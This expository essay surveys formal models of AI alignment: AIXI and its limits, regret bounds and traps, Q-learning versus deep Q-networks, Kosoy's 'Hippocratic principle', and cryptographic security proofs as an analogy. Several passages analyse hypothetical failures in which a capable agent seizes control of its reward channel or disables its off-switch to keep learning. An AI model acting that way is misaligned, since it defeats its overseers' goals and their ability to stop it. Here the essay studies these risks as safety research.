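# Idealised formal models of AI alignment and their implementation in real systems

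## Formal models of alignment and what they leave out

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend it to. If an owner wants a clean floor, a robot that cleans the floor is aligned with the owner, but one that has learned to cover its own dirt sensor is not, even if both robots' sensors give the same readings.

In much alignment research, people train a system, test it, and correct the problems they find. Formal alignment theorists instead describe an agent mathematically and try to prove how it will behave, including in situations that nobody has tested. These idealised agents have unlimited computation, a clean boundary between themselves and the world, and a goal that someone has written down. Real AI systems are trained and physical, and have limited time and memory. Researchers disagree about how far proofs about idealised agents apply to them.

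The usual formal model of an agent has few parts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns a perception. A policy is a rule that determines the next action from the whole history. To prove something about an agent, a theorist chooses a class of environments and a standard of success, then shows that the agent's policy meets the standard in every environment in the class, or on average across the class.

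*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an overview of one research programme of this kind, argues that a proof of alignment would reduce the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, though it would not bring absolute confidence. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a string of heuristic steps, any of which might hide an assumption. Someone would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the actual implementation. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) similarly separates the question of precisely what problem a system is meant to solve from the question of precisely why a particular practical system should be expected to solve it. Soares and Fallenstein thought the second question had to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, and set to work on the first.

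Researchers call this work agent foundations. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) places it somewhere between mathematics and science because it studies a real phenomenon, agents, with almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair sees no use for experiments in it, arguing that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and that current models do not display the relevant properties. His precedent is Turing, who developed a theory of computation without settling its questions by experiment. A commenter under the essay replies that humans and current models are both somewhat agentic and can be studied, so there is little reason to trust a theory about a future machine if it has no consequences for either. The commenter adds that computation may be a lucky case, since many intuitive notions have never been given a neat formal definition. If these objections are right, the theorems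 could still be valid but describe the wrong object.

### AIXI

The object in question is very often AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that Kosoy takes as the starting point of the learning-theoretic agenda. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

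Here *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life, and *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The last sum is the agent's model of the world. Each *q* is a computer program that represents a hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the sum restricts it to programs whose output matches everything the agent has perceived so far, together with the particular future under consideration. Each such program gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. This formalises Occam's razor by favouring shorter programs, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The agent learns by discarding programs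 whose output conflicts with what has happened.

The square bracket contains the goal, which is the total reward from now until the end. Reward is a number that comes with each observation. For a chess player, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time.

The alternating maxima and sums are the planning step. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each maximum picks the best action given what it has perceived by then. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next. AIXI in effect searches the whole tree of its possible futures, up to the end of its lifetime. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that reduces uncertainty is worth taking whenever the information should lead to enough later reward to justify it.

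The central result proved about AIXI, as stated in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), is that no other agent achieves higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI does not necessarily get the highest possible reward in any particular environment.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, even a policy of repeating one action forever. This is because, for any policy, the class contains environments in which departing from it lowers reward. The 2002 theorem is true, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.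 The result about average reward does, but only relative to a choice of *U*. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the weights that a different universal machine assigns.

### What the model leaves out

Kosoy's overview lists the problems that a better theory would have to solve, which are also the problems that AIXI assumes away.

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly; at best, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Hutter constructed a computable relative, AIXI*tl*, that outperforms any agent limited to time *t* and program length *l*, but its running time is of the order *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>. For programs of 1,000 bits, the factor 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Cruder approximations can be run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being given the rules. Near-optimal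 behaviour is also feasible in reasonable time for some restricted sets of hypotheses. According to Kosoy, these sets usually contain no preference for simplicity, are too limited to describe the real world, and exclude irreversible events.

Excluding traps matters a good deal. A trap is an irreversible transition, after which a learner cannot recover what it lost. Kosoy gives a minimal example with two possible worlds and two actions. In world 1, action A leads permanently to a state with reward −1, and action B leads permanently to one with reward +1. In world 2, the outcomes are reversed. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it acts.

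Theorists usually judge a learner by a regret bound, a guarantee on how much worse it does than a reference policy. Suppose the reference is the best policy for the actual world, and the agent chooses A with probability *p*. Over *T* cycles, its expected loss against the reference is 2*pT* in world 1 and 2(1−*p*)*T* in world 2. These sum to 2*T*, so whatever *p* is, the expected loss is at least *T* in at least one world. Under a useful bound, the average loss per cycle would shrink towards zero as *T* grows, but in that world it stays at 1 or above. No amount of computation helps, because the evidence arrives only after the choice is made. AIXI still takes whichever action its prior favours, which is best on average under that prior but could be ruinous in the actual world. Kosoy attributes the problem to the conventional form of the guarantee, rather than to the agent.

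Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, call the same puzzle "Heaven or Hell". They observe that nearly all reinforcement learning theory avoids it by assuming that every error is recoverable, which is implausible in surgery or driving. They instead let the agent consult a mentor. They prove that the agent's average loss relative to the mentor goes to zero, while its requests for help become ever rarer, provided that lessons transfer between similar states and the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn. A guarantee is therefore possible in a world with traps, but it requires help from outside the agent.

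Believing in a trap that does not exist can also do damage. Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior", which puts a large weight on the hypothesis that any departure from some chosen policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because following the policy produces the same observations whether or not the punishment is real.

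Even without traps, learning can be impractically slow. In Kosoy's password game, the agent earns nothing until it enters the right string of bits. A 41-bit password takes about a trillion attempts on average, even though the game has a short description and every wrong guess is harmless.

All these guarantees also rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. AIXI considers every computable environment but is not itself computable, so a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the set. The problem is worse for limited agents, which can only consider hypotheses that take little compute to simulate, and the real world is not one of them. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither calculation ends. One partial repair gives all agents access to a shared "reflective oracle", though Kosoy objects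 that this amounts to designing them centrally to be compatible. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) proposes a framework whose hypotheses allow for other universal agents. The paper also notes that realizability is not sufficient. With a bad enough prior, AIXI does not come to act optimally in every computable environment, as theorists had once conjectured it would.

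The next omission, perhaps the most awkward for a theory of alignment, concerns goals. AIXI's reward is part of what it perceives, whereas people mostly care about things they do not perceive directly, such as how many people have malaria. Soares and Fallenstein expect that an agent very good at maximising a perceived reward would find clever ways to seize control of the channel through which the reward arrives, as in the example of the cleaning robot with the covered sensor. Kosoy finds the obvious repair, replacing the real goal *U*(*x*) with its expected value given the observations *d*, *U*′(*d*) = E[*U*(*x*) | *d*], inadequate for two reasons. The expectation averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about *U*′ need not hold for *U* in the actual one. Agents with different sensors also have no natural common space in which to compare their goals, so one cannot even state within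 this framework that a machine's preferences are aligned with a person's.

Hutter's formal model also treats the agent and the environment as two separate machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot touch. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, and events there can damage or rewrite it. Theorists study this situation as embedded agency. Separating the agent from the world also distorts the simplicity weighting, because AIXI measures simplicity in terms of the agent's own observations and actions. Kosoy points out that physical theories are simple in terms of particles and fields but would be very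 complicated as equations for the colours at each point of someone's retina.

Finally, AIXI describes what an ideal agent would do, but it offers no way to tell whether a given object, such as a person or a neural network, is an agent at all, or what its goals are.

### Why theorists begin with unlimited computation

Given all this, starting from AIXI may look perverse. The standard defence is a piece of history about chess.

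In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton, must conceal a human player, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backward to find which positions are won, drawn or lost. With about 30 legal moves per position and 40 moves per side, a game has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible variations. At one variation per microsecond, calculating the first move would take more than 10<sup>90</sup> years.

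Shannon then described what a real machine could do. It would search only a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. The score approximates a position's true value, and the short search approximates the complete search of the perfect algorithm. Engineers therefore knew what they were approximating and in which direction to improve it. They still needed further ideas, and it was 1997 before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

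The article *Unbounded analysis* argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and a faster machine would not have given it to him. Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess, and Soares and Fallenstein want a comparable description for general intelligence. Hutter similarly observes that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely enough. AIXI was his proposal for a precise definition of the problem of general intelligence.

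The method has known pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* also warns that a theorist can simplify away whatever was confusing, or hide it in a term that no one knows how to calculate. It suggests that a paper that was too easy to write is a bad sign.

The chess comparison also understates AIXI's limitations. Shannon's perfect player and his practical one follow the same rules and differ only in how much of the game tree they examine. Some of AIXI's omissions are similarly matters of computation, but more computation would not change the fact that its goal is defined by the reward channel or that the model places the agent outside the world.

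Another difference is that Shannon designed his practical program as an approximation to the perfect one, whereas developers do not generally design today's AI systems as approximations to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice, which they compare to the gap between thermodynamics and a recipe for building an engine. But they write that training a large network to predict text can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of AIXI's predictive part. They consider it an open question whether further training also teaches such a network to plan in anything like the way AIXI does. The founders of a new safety laboratory go further in *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026). They believe that agents which keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, though they grant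 that this claim still needs to be made rigorous.

Some theorems are closer to running code than those about AIXI, but even people who accept the mathematics disagree about what it predicts. Nobody wrote down the algorithm inside a trained network, so researchers can't simply read it to check whether it satisfies a theorem's assumptions. It is therefore unclear what they can conclude about the network from the theorem.

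## How close a theorem can stand to the running system

What researchers can conclude from a theorem depends partly on what they want it for. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Cole Wyeth distinguishes between modelling, which means predicting what powerful agents will do, whoever builds them, and implementation, which means developing a theory to turn into code.

Wyeth mostly works with models. For example, he draws the same conclusion from AIXI as Soares and Fallenstein, that a very intelligent reward-seeker would probably seize control of its reward channel. This conclusion is useful even if nobody runs AIXI. He thinks unlimited computation is a roughly appropriate assumption for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with. For agents of similar intelligence that reason about one another, he would use reflective oracles instead. He picks a model to suit the question because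 he is not sure that any single theory of agency applies in every context.

Other theorists want to build what they describe. Wyeth's examples are Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, and Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesian theory lets a hypothesis describe some aspects of the world and leave others open. Wyeth believes both plan to develop their theories until someone can program them. He hopes they succeed but suspects they will find it hard to overtake deep learning. He also doubts that a learner with a transparent design is necessarily safer.

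He attributes the same plan to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. A commenter who helped Issa Rice write a paper on how MIRI's research might prove useful calls this wrong. According to the commenter, MIRI's researchers wanted to become less confused about what agents are. Building a reliable one was a distant goal, as building rockets might be for a high-school physics student, and only two of the pathways in Rice's paper involved building agents. MIRI gave up the work largely because it was going too slowly to keep pace with language models. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda fits the commenter's version better, since it put off the question of why any practical system would work. The dispute affects how one should judge the theorems, because being unable to build from them would be a serious defect if they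 were meant as a blueprint, but a much smaller one if they were meant to clear up confusion.

### Four positions and three measures

Kosoy replied to Wyeth that modelling and implementation are the ends of a spectrum, and described four positions along it:

1. The theorem is about the exact algorithm in the AI. Developers could even use formal verification, in which software checks a proof about the code itself.
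2. The theorem is about an algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical, perhaps because it could not compete with other designs. The real code is conceptually very close to it, and there are good arguments that the differences do not undermine safety.
3. The algorithm in the theorem only inspired the real one. Heuristics do much of the work, and there is some reason to hope that they leave the safety properties intact.
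4. The theorem is about something like AIXI, which is completely infeasible and bears little direct resemblance to the AI's algorithm. There is still some reason to believe that real systems will have similar properties.

Kosoy then breaks the comparison down into three measures. The first is how close the object in the theorem is to the actual code, judged by the strength of the arguments for treating them alike. These range from "they are literally the same", through solid evidence, to intuition. The second is the strength of the evidence for the formal statement, which may be a full proof or only a serious but failed attempt to disprove it. The third is how justified and testable the model's assumptions are, and in particular whether they assume away the core of the problem. A theory can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the theorem that AIXI earns the highest average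 reward has a proof, but AIXI is very far from any running code.

For safety, Kosoy wants theorems to apply as closely as possible to the code that runs. She still thinks more distant models are useful as a backup that is better than nothing, as a way to demonstrate threats, and as a check on whether a theory is heading in the right direction. She also suggests ways to include a heuristic in a system while keeping some guarantee for the whole system. Wyeth accepts the spectrum but thinks it is unrealistic to expect theorems about anything closer to the code than an algorithm that inspired it.

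In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described three ways that theory might be applied in practice. Researchers might develop a mathematical theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine this with a theory of agents. That would bring theorems closer to the kind of systems companies already build. They might instead use the theory of agents to design new algorithms that they understand from the start. If neither approach works, they could reason by analogy from a toy algorithm with a rigorous argument for its alignment to a heuristic algorithm that lacks one. Kosoy doesn't think extrapolating from experiments alone is a reliable substitute for theory, because trends can change abruptly and developers can switch to algorithms that behave differently.

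In the interview and in her reply to Wyeth, she illustrates the analogy with the relation between Q-learning and deep Q-learning. The example is useful because both the theorem and the experiments exist.

### What the Q-learning theorem requires

Q-learning is a way to learn by trial and error which actions pay off. For every state *x* and action *a*, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*x*, *a*) of the total reward it will collect if it takes *a* now and acts optimally afterwards. A discount factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. When the agent takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *y*, it updates the estimate:

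$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[\,r+\gamma\max_b Q(y,b)\,\bigr]$$

The step size *α* determines how far the old estimate moves towards the target in the square bracket. The target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, so the agent partly learns one guess from another, which is called bootstrapping.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the algorithm's estimates of action values converge to the true values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The world must have finitely many states and actions, and what happens next may depend only on the current state and action. Rewards must be bounded and the discount factor must be below 1. The agent must store a separate estimate for each state and action in a look-up table, and must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each table entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity,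 so that the agent can correct any initial error, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise dies away. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

The result now scores about as high as possible on Kosoy's measure of evidence. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a version of the proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. Zhang had a practical reason to write it, since published convergence proofs in the field have contained serious errors, including a peer-reviewed one with a major result that is wrong, according to its erratum.

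Even here there are gaps between theorem and practice. Many early proofs assumed that the step size for each table entry shrinks according to how often the agent has visited it, a method practitioners rarely use. Zhang proved convergence without this assumption, but only for particular schedules of shrinking steps. The Lean theorem also concerns exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them. Strictly, then, a program that runs textbook Q-learning is at Kosoy's second position, because its algorithm is very close to the theorem's but not identical.

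A deep Q-network, or DQN, is much further away. It replaces the table with a neural network, which takes in recent images from a video game and outputs an estimate for each action. DQN learned to play many Atari games well. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained many variants of it, and their set-up can be compared with the theorem's conditions:

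| Condition | DQN in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Bounded rewards and a discount below 1 | Holds: rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the discount is 0.99 |
| The agent sees the full current state | Uncertain: the network sees a few recent frames |
| Every action tried infinitely often in every state | Fails: a run lasts about 20 million frames |
| Step sizes whose squares have a finite sum | Fails: the step-size setting is a constant 0.0001 |
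| A separate estimate for every state and action | Fails: all the estimates share the network's weights |

The shared weights matter most, as a standard example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows. The example has two states, the first leading to the second, and no reward, so the true value of both states is zero. The learner has a single weight *w* and estimates their values as *w* and 2*w*. It updates only at the first state, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The target is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*, and the current estimate is *w*, so the weight changes by 0.1 × (1.8*w* − *w*) = 0.08*w*.

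Each update therefore multiplies *w* by 1.08. After 100 updates, the error is about 2,200 times its initial size. The error grows because raising the estimate for the first state raises the target by more.

The error can grow even when the learner also updates the second state. Suppose that the second state leads back to itself and the learner updates the two in turn. An update at the second state multiplies *w* by 0.96, so each pair of updates still multiplies it by about 1.04. Values stored in a table would converge to zero on the same schedule. Shrinking the steps does not help, because the theorem requires steps that add up to infinity, and with such steps the error still grows without limit. The error does shrink if the learner updates the second state at least twice as often as the first, which it would do if it followed the agent through this world.

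The failure thus takes a combination of shared weights, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, known as the "deadly triad". In off-policy learning, the updates do not match how often the policy being evaluated would visit each state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN has all three ingredients, since it also learns from stored experience that may not match its current policy. Another textbook, *Learning to Play* (2026), notes that on-policy learning can diverge too, so removing one ingredient is not always enough.

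### Predicting failure and predicting success

Wyeth is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why an alignment plan will fail, but asks for much more before concluding that one will work. A superintelligent agent pursues its goal so hard that an almost correct goal may not be good enough, and any feature the model omits could be the one that matters. A single failure would refute a claim of safety, which must hold despite these omissions and remain true as the agent becomes vastly more intelligent. This is why Wyeth likes models such as AIXI, in which intelligence has already reached its limit.

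One commenter suggests that an agent that knows its goal is imperfect could use its intelligence to find and fix the flaw. Wyeth does not think this immediately solves the problem, and the commenter concedes that the repair would have to outpace the harm.

Q-learning provides a test of the asymmetry, because theory gave both alarming and reassuring predictions about DQN. The alarming one was that its estimates might grow without limit, as in the two-state example. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran each of 336 settings three times on each of 57 Atari games, and the estimates never grew without limit.

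With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, yet 61% of runs with the plain Q-learning update produced value estimates above that. Estimates often passed a million before falling back to a plausible size. The agents in these runs tended to play worse, though some played reasonably well, apparently because they still ranked their actions in roughly the right order.

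The theory of the deadly triad also predicted several effects correctly. With the plain update, the share of runs with impossible estimates fell from 94% to 21% when the agent counted ten steps of real reward before bootstrapping instead of one. Sampling the stored experience more unevenly, which makes learning more off-policy, raised the share from 52% to 77%.

Under the plain update, larger networks were less stable than small ones, producing impossible estimates in 67% of runs against 53%. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because estimates stored in a table do not diverge and a larger network might behave more like a table. The largest networks in the study had only 512 units in their main hidden layer, so Kosoy's warning about extrapolating from trends applies to these results as well.

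The unlimited growth seems to depend on details. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave the learner in the two-state example one more adjustable parameter, its estimates first shot up and then converged to zero, much as in the games. Similarly, researchers widely believed that linear Q-learning, in which the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, could diverge, until Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights eventually stay bounded if the agent explores in a suitable way. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) showed how quickly the weights approach the bounded region, but they need not settle on the correct values within it. The paper also lists four analyses of Q-learning with neural networks, all of which modify the basic algorithm. Two of them force the weights to stay in a bounded region and assume that the data come from a near-optimal policy.

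Theory this far from the running system can still guide design. When Q-values are stored in a table, the expected update shrinks the largest error, because the discount scales down any mistake in the next state's value. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) examined when this remains approximately true of a deep network in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*. They used the answer to build an algorithm that learned stably on standard control tasks without the usual tricks, such as taking targets from an older copy of the network.

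Wyeth's asymmetry therefore holds better for arguments than for forecasts. The two-state example refutes the claim that bootstrapping with shared weights is always stable. It does not show that a particular network will diverge, because a forecast of failure depends on details the model omits, just as a forecast of success does. Likewise, AIXI is a good counterexample to the claim that a capable planner will leave its reward channel alone, but weaker evidence about what a given trained network will do. As Wyeth notes, AIXI explicitly plans to maximise reward, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses reward during training and later executes the behaviour that training produced. There is still a practical case for treating forecasts of failure and success differently, because wrongly rejecting a plan usually does less harm than wrongly trusting one.

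### Guarantees that name no algorithm

Because so much can depend on an algorithm's details, one approach is to state the guarantee without specifying an algorithm. Vanessa Kosoy first defines a precise criterion such that any system meeting it would be safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Steven Byrnes expresses doubts about this approach in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021).

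One such criterion is Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" that an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. In Kosoy's scheme, the AI and the user share a keyboard, and at first the AI mostly lets the user type while it learns to predict what she will do and how she will later rate her chances of success. It can then sample a few actions she might have taken and choose the one it expects her to rate best. In Byrnes's illustration, the user has at most a 1% chance of doing something disastrous in the next hour, so choosing among five samples raises the risk to at most 5%. The AI takes over only if it can show that the likely benefit outweighs this risk.

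Byrnes accepts that the scheme would be safe if the predictions were accurate and the AI could act only through the keyboard. He is suspicious, though, of how indirectly the proof would deal with familiar dangers. For example, the AI supposedly wouldn't seize control of its off-switch, because that would earn a bad score and the regret bound rules out bad scores. But to predict what will come of a new idea, the AI may have to think of the idea first, and Byrnes argues that this takes planning, subgoals and trial and error within its own thinking. An AI that thinks in this way might disable its off-switch to go on learning. Byrnes expects that nobody could prove a regret bound for such an algorithm without first tackling these dangers explicitly.

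Kosoy replies that she assumes no particular class of algorithms. A regret bound is a requirement for an algorithm to meet, and Q-learning meets one. She concedes that researchers cannot prove much about deep Q-learning because they understand deep learning poorly. But she claims that every reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep ones, must have regret that vanishes, relative to some natural prior, as the algorithm gives more weight to the distant future. For deep networks, nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

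The bound's usefulness depends heavily on which priors count as "natural". Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make almost any policy look optimal, so a developer can infer little about where the network will do well from a bound relative to an unspecified prior. Byrnes seems to be right on this point. One can state a criterion without knowing the algorithm, but one has to know something about a system to prove that it meets the criterion.

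He also complains that the proof looks too easy, and Kosoy answers with an analogy to cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol resists every attack the model allows without listing the attacks, but the proof takes hard work and depends on assumptions that nobody knows how to prove.

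## How a cryptographic security proof works

The method behind Kosoy's analogy has four steps. A cryptographer specifies what kind of object the scheme is, defines a game that an adversary wins by breaking the scheme, assumes that some well-studied problem is hard, and proves that anyone who could win the game could also solve the problem.

### From attacks to definitions

Before 1982, according to *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012), cryptographers would devise a scheme, wait for someone to attack it, revise it and wait again. The only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. Some people still thought this way after 1982. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) describes an explanation of Kerberos, a login system from MIT, written as a four-act play. A developer called Athena redesigns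 her protocol each time Euripides breaks it, until he runs out of complaints.

Goldwasser and Micali (1982) made the change in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*. They wanted to let people play cards over the telephone, which is impossible if an opponent can work out even the colour of an encrypted card. The public-key schemes of the time used trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali compared them to a handkerchief over the face, since your mother would still recognise you and strangers could still see your height and hair colour. Likewise, a function that is hard to reverse in general may be easy to reverse for English sentences, and it may reveal part of a message even when it hides the whole.

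A scheme by Michael Rabin had the first weakness even though it came with a proof. It encrypts a message *m* as the remainder of *m*² on division by *N*, where *N* is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots for even 1% of such squares can factor *N*. Suppose you have a box that finds them. You pick a random number *i*, square it and feed in the result. The square has four roots and the box cannot know which one you started from, so half of its answers are roots other than *i* and −*i*. Such a pair gives away the factors. For *N* = 77, both 2 and 9 have the square 4, and their difference and sum, 7 and 11, are the factors of 77. (For larger numbers, the difference shares a factor with *N* that is easy to extract.)

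This is a correct reduction, but Rabin's theorem was about recovering random numbers, and users cared about messages. Goldwasser and Micali noticed that real messages may be so rare among the numbers below *N* that a random number is practically never one. A box that decodes only real messages would then return nothing for the square of a random number, and for the square of a message it would return the message you already had. Someone with this box could read every message and still be unable to factor *N*.

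Goldwasser and Micali began by defining security. A scheme is secure if, for any yes-or-no property of the message that is easy to compute, no feasible adversary who has seen the ciphertext can guess the answer noticeably better than someone who has not. No trapdoor function meets this standard, because "this message encrypts to an even number" is a property of the message, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can check it. The sender must instead use randomness when encrypting, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali built such a scheme and proved it secure, assuming that it is hard to tell whether certain numbers are squares modulo *N* without knowing the factors of *N*. Gauss had discussed that problem in 1801. Rogaway estimates that roughly half of all academic work in cryptography now follows their approach.

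### A scheme and a game

The approach is easier to follow in a scheme where Alice and Bob already share a secret key. The first step is to define the syntax. An encryption scheme consists of three algorithms, which choose a key, encrypt and decrypt, and decryption must undo encryption. A scheme that sends every message unchanged meets this definition, though it is useless. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, recommends always separating the definition of what an object is from the definition of how good it is, since the second requires the first.

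The example scheme uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing a message with a random string hides it completely, and XORing the result with the same string recovers it. But each random string is safe to use only once. LibreTexts' *CPA-Secure Encryption Based On PRFs* suggests imagining that Alice and Bob share an enormous table of random strings. To encrypt *m*, Alice picks a row number *r* at random, XORs *m* with the string in that row, and sends the result along with *r*. An eavesdropper learns the row number but not the string in that row.

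No one could store a table with 2<sup>128</sup> rows, so Alice and Bob use a function *F* that computes each entry from *r* and their short secret key. The ciphertext is

$$(r,\; F(r)\oplus m)$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Bob computes *F*(*r*) himself and XORs it with the second part to recover *m*.

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) defines the security of an encryption scheme with a game. The game picks a secret key and chooses "left" or "right". The adversary submits pairs of messages and, for each pair, receives an encryption of the message on the chosen side. It can use earlier replies to choose its next pair. After *q* pairs, it guesses which side was chosen. Its advantage is the probability that it answers "right" when the game encrypts the right-hand messages, minus the probability that it answers "right" when the game encrypts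 the left-hand ones. Blind guessing has advantage 0, and an adversary that is never wrong has advantage 1.

The two messages in a pair must have the same length, because these schemes are not designed to hide length. The adversary can immediately defeat a scheme without randomness by submitting (*a*, *b*) and then (*a*, *c*). If the two ciphertexts are identical, they encrypt the left-hand message.

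The game lets the adversary choose what Alice encrypts, which few real eavesdroppers can do. Rogaway defends this kind of exaggeration, arguing that simple, pessimistic definitions are more useful for basic components than realistic, complicated ones. A scheme that withstands this adversary also withstands weaker ones. But the guarantee does not cover powers that the game leaves out, such as getting altered ciphertexts decrypted. An adversary with that power could flip one bit in the second part of a ciphertext, get the result decrypted, and flip the same bit back in the decrypted message to read the original.

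### The proof in full

The hardness assumption is that *F* is a pseudorandom function, which is defined by a second game. The adversary in this game, called a distinguisher, receives a box that contains either *F* with a random key or a table of truly random strings. It may look up *q* entries before it guesses which. Let *δ* be the largest advantage that any distinguisher can achieve with a given amount of time and *q* lookups. *F* is pseudorandom if *δ* is tiny for any feasible amount of time. In practice *F* might be AES, a standard cipher that cryptanalysts have tried hard to break.

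An adversary against the encryption scheme can win either by detecting a difference between *F* and a random table or by exploiting a case where Alice happens to pick the same *r* twice. The proof limits how much the adversary can gain from each.

If an adversary *A* does better against the real scheme than against an imaginary version that uses a random table, we can use *A* to build a distinguisher *D*. *D* secretly chooses left or right and runs *A*. Whenever *A* submits a pair of messages, *D* picks a random *r*, looks up *r* in its box, XORs the result with the message on the chosen side, and gives *A* the ciphertext. If *A* guesses the side correctly, *D* answers "*F*". Otherwise, it answers "table".

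*D* works regardless of how *A* guesses. An adversary with advantage *α* guesses the side correctly with probability (1 + *α*)/2. *D*'s advantage is therefore half the difference between *A*'s advantages against the real and imaginary schemes. Since no distinguisher with *D*'s resources can have an advantage above *δ*, *A*'s two advantages can differ by at most 2*δ*.

It remains to limit *A*'s advantage against the imaginary version. As long as every *r* is different, each message is XORed with a random string that nobody has used before. The ciphertexts are then random strings that have nothing to do with the messages, so *A* can only guess. Its advantage is at most the probability that some *r* repeats. Among *q* ciphertexts there are *q*(*q* − 1)/2 pairs, and if *r* has *n* bits, each pair matches with probability 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of any match is therefore less than *q*²/2<sup>*n*+1</sup>,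 and altogether

$$\text{advantage}\;\le\; 2\delta+\frac{q^2}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

With *n* = 128 and 2<sup>40</sup> messages (about a trillion), the repeat term is 2<sup>80</sup>/2<sup>129</sup> = 2<sup>−49</sup>, or roughly one in 560 trillion. Unlike a random table, AES never gives the same output for two different inputs, and allowing for this adds a term of similar size. With *n* = 64 and 2<sup>32</sup> messages, the repeat term is 2<sup>64</sup>/2<sup>65</sup>, or one half, which makes the proof's guarantee useless. The older cipher DES works on 64-bit blocks, and 2<sup>32</sup> of those hold only about 34 gigabytes.

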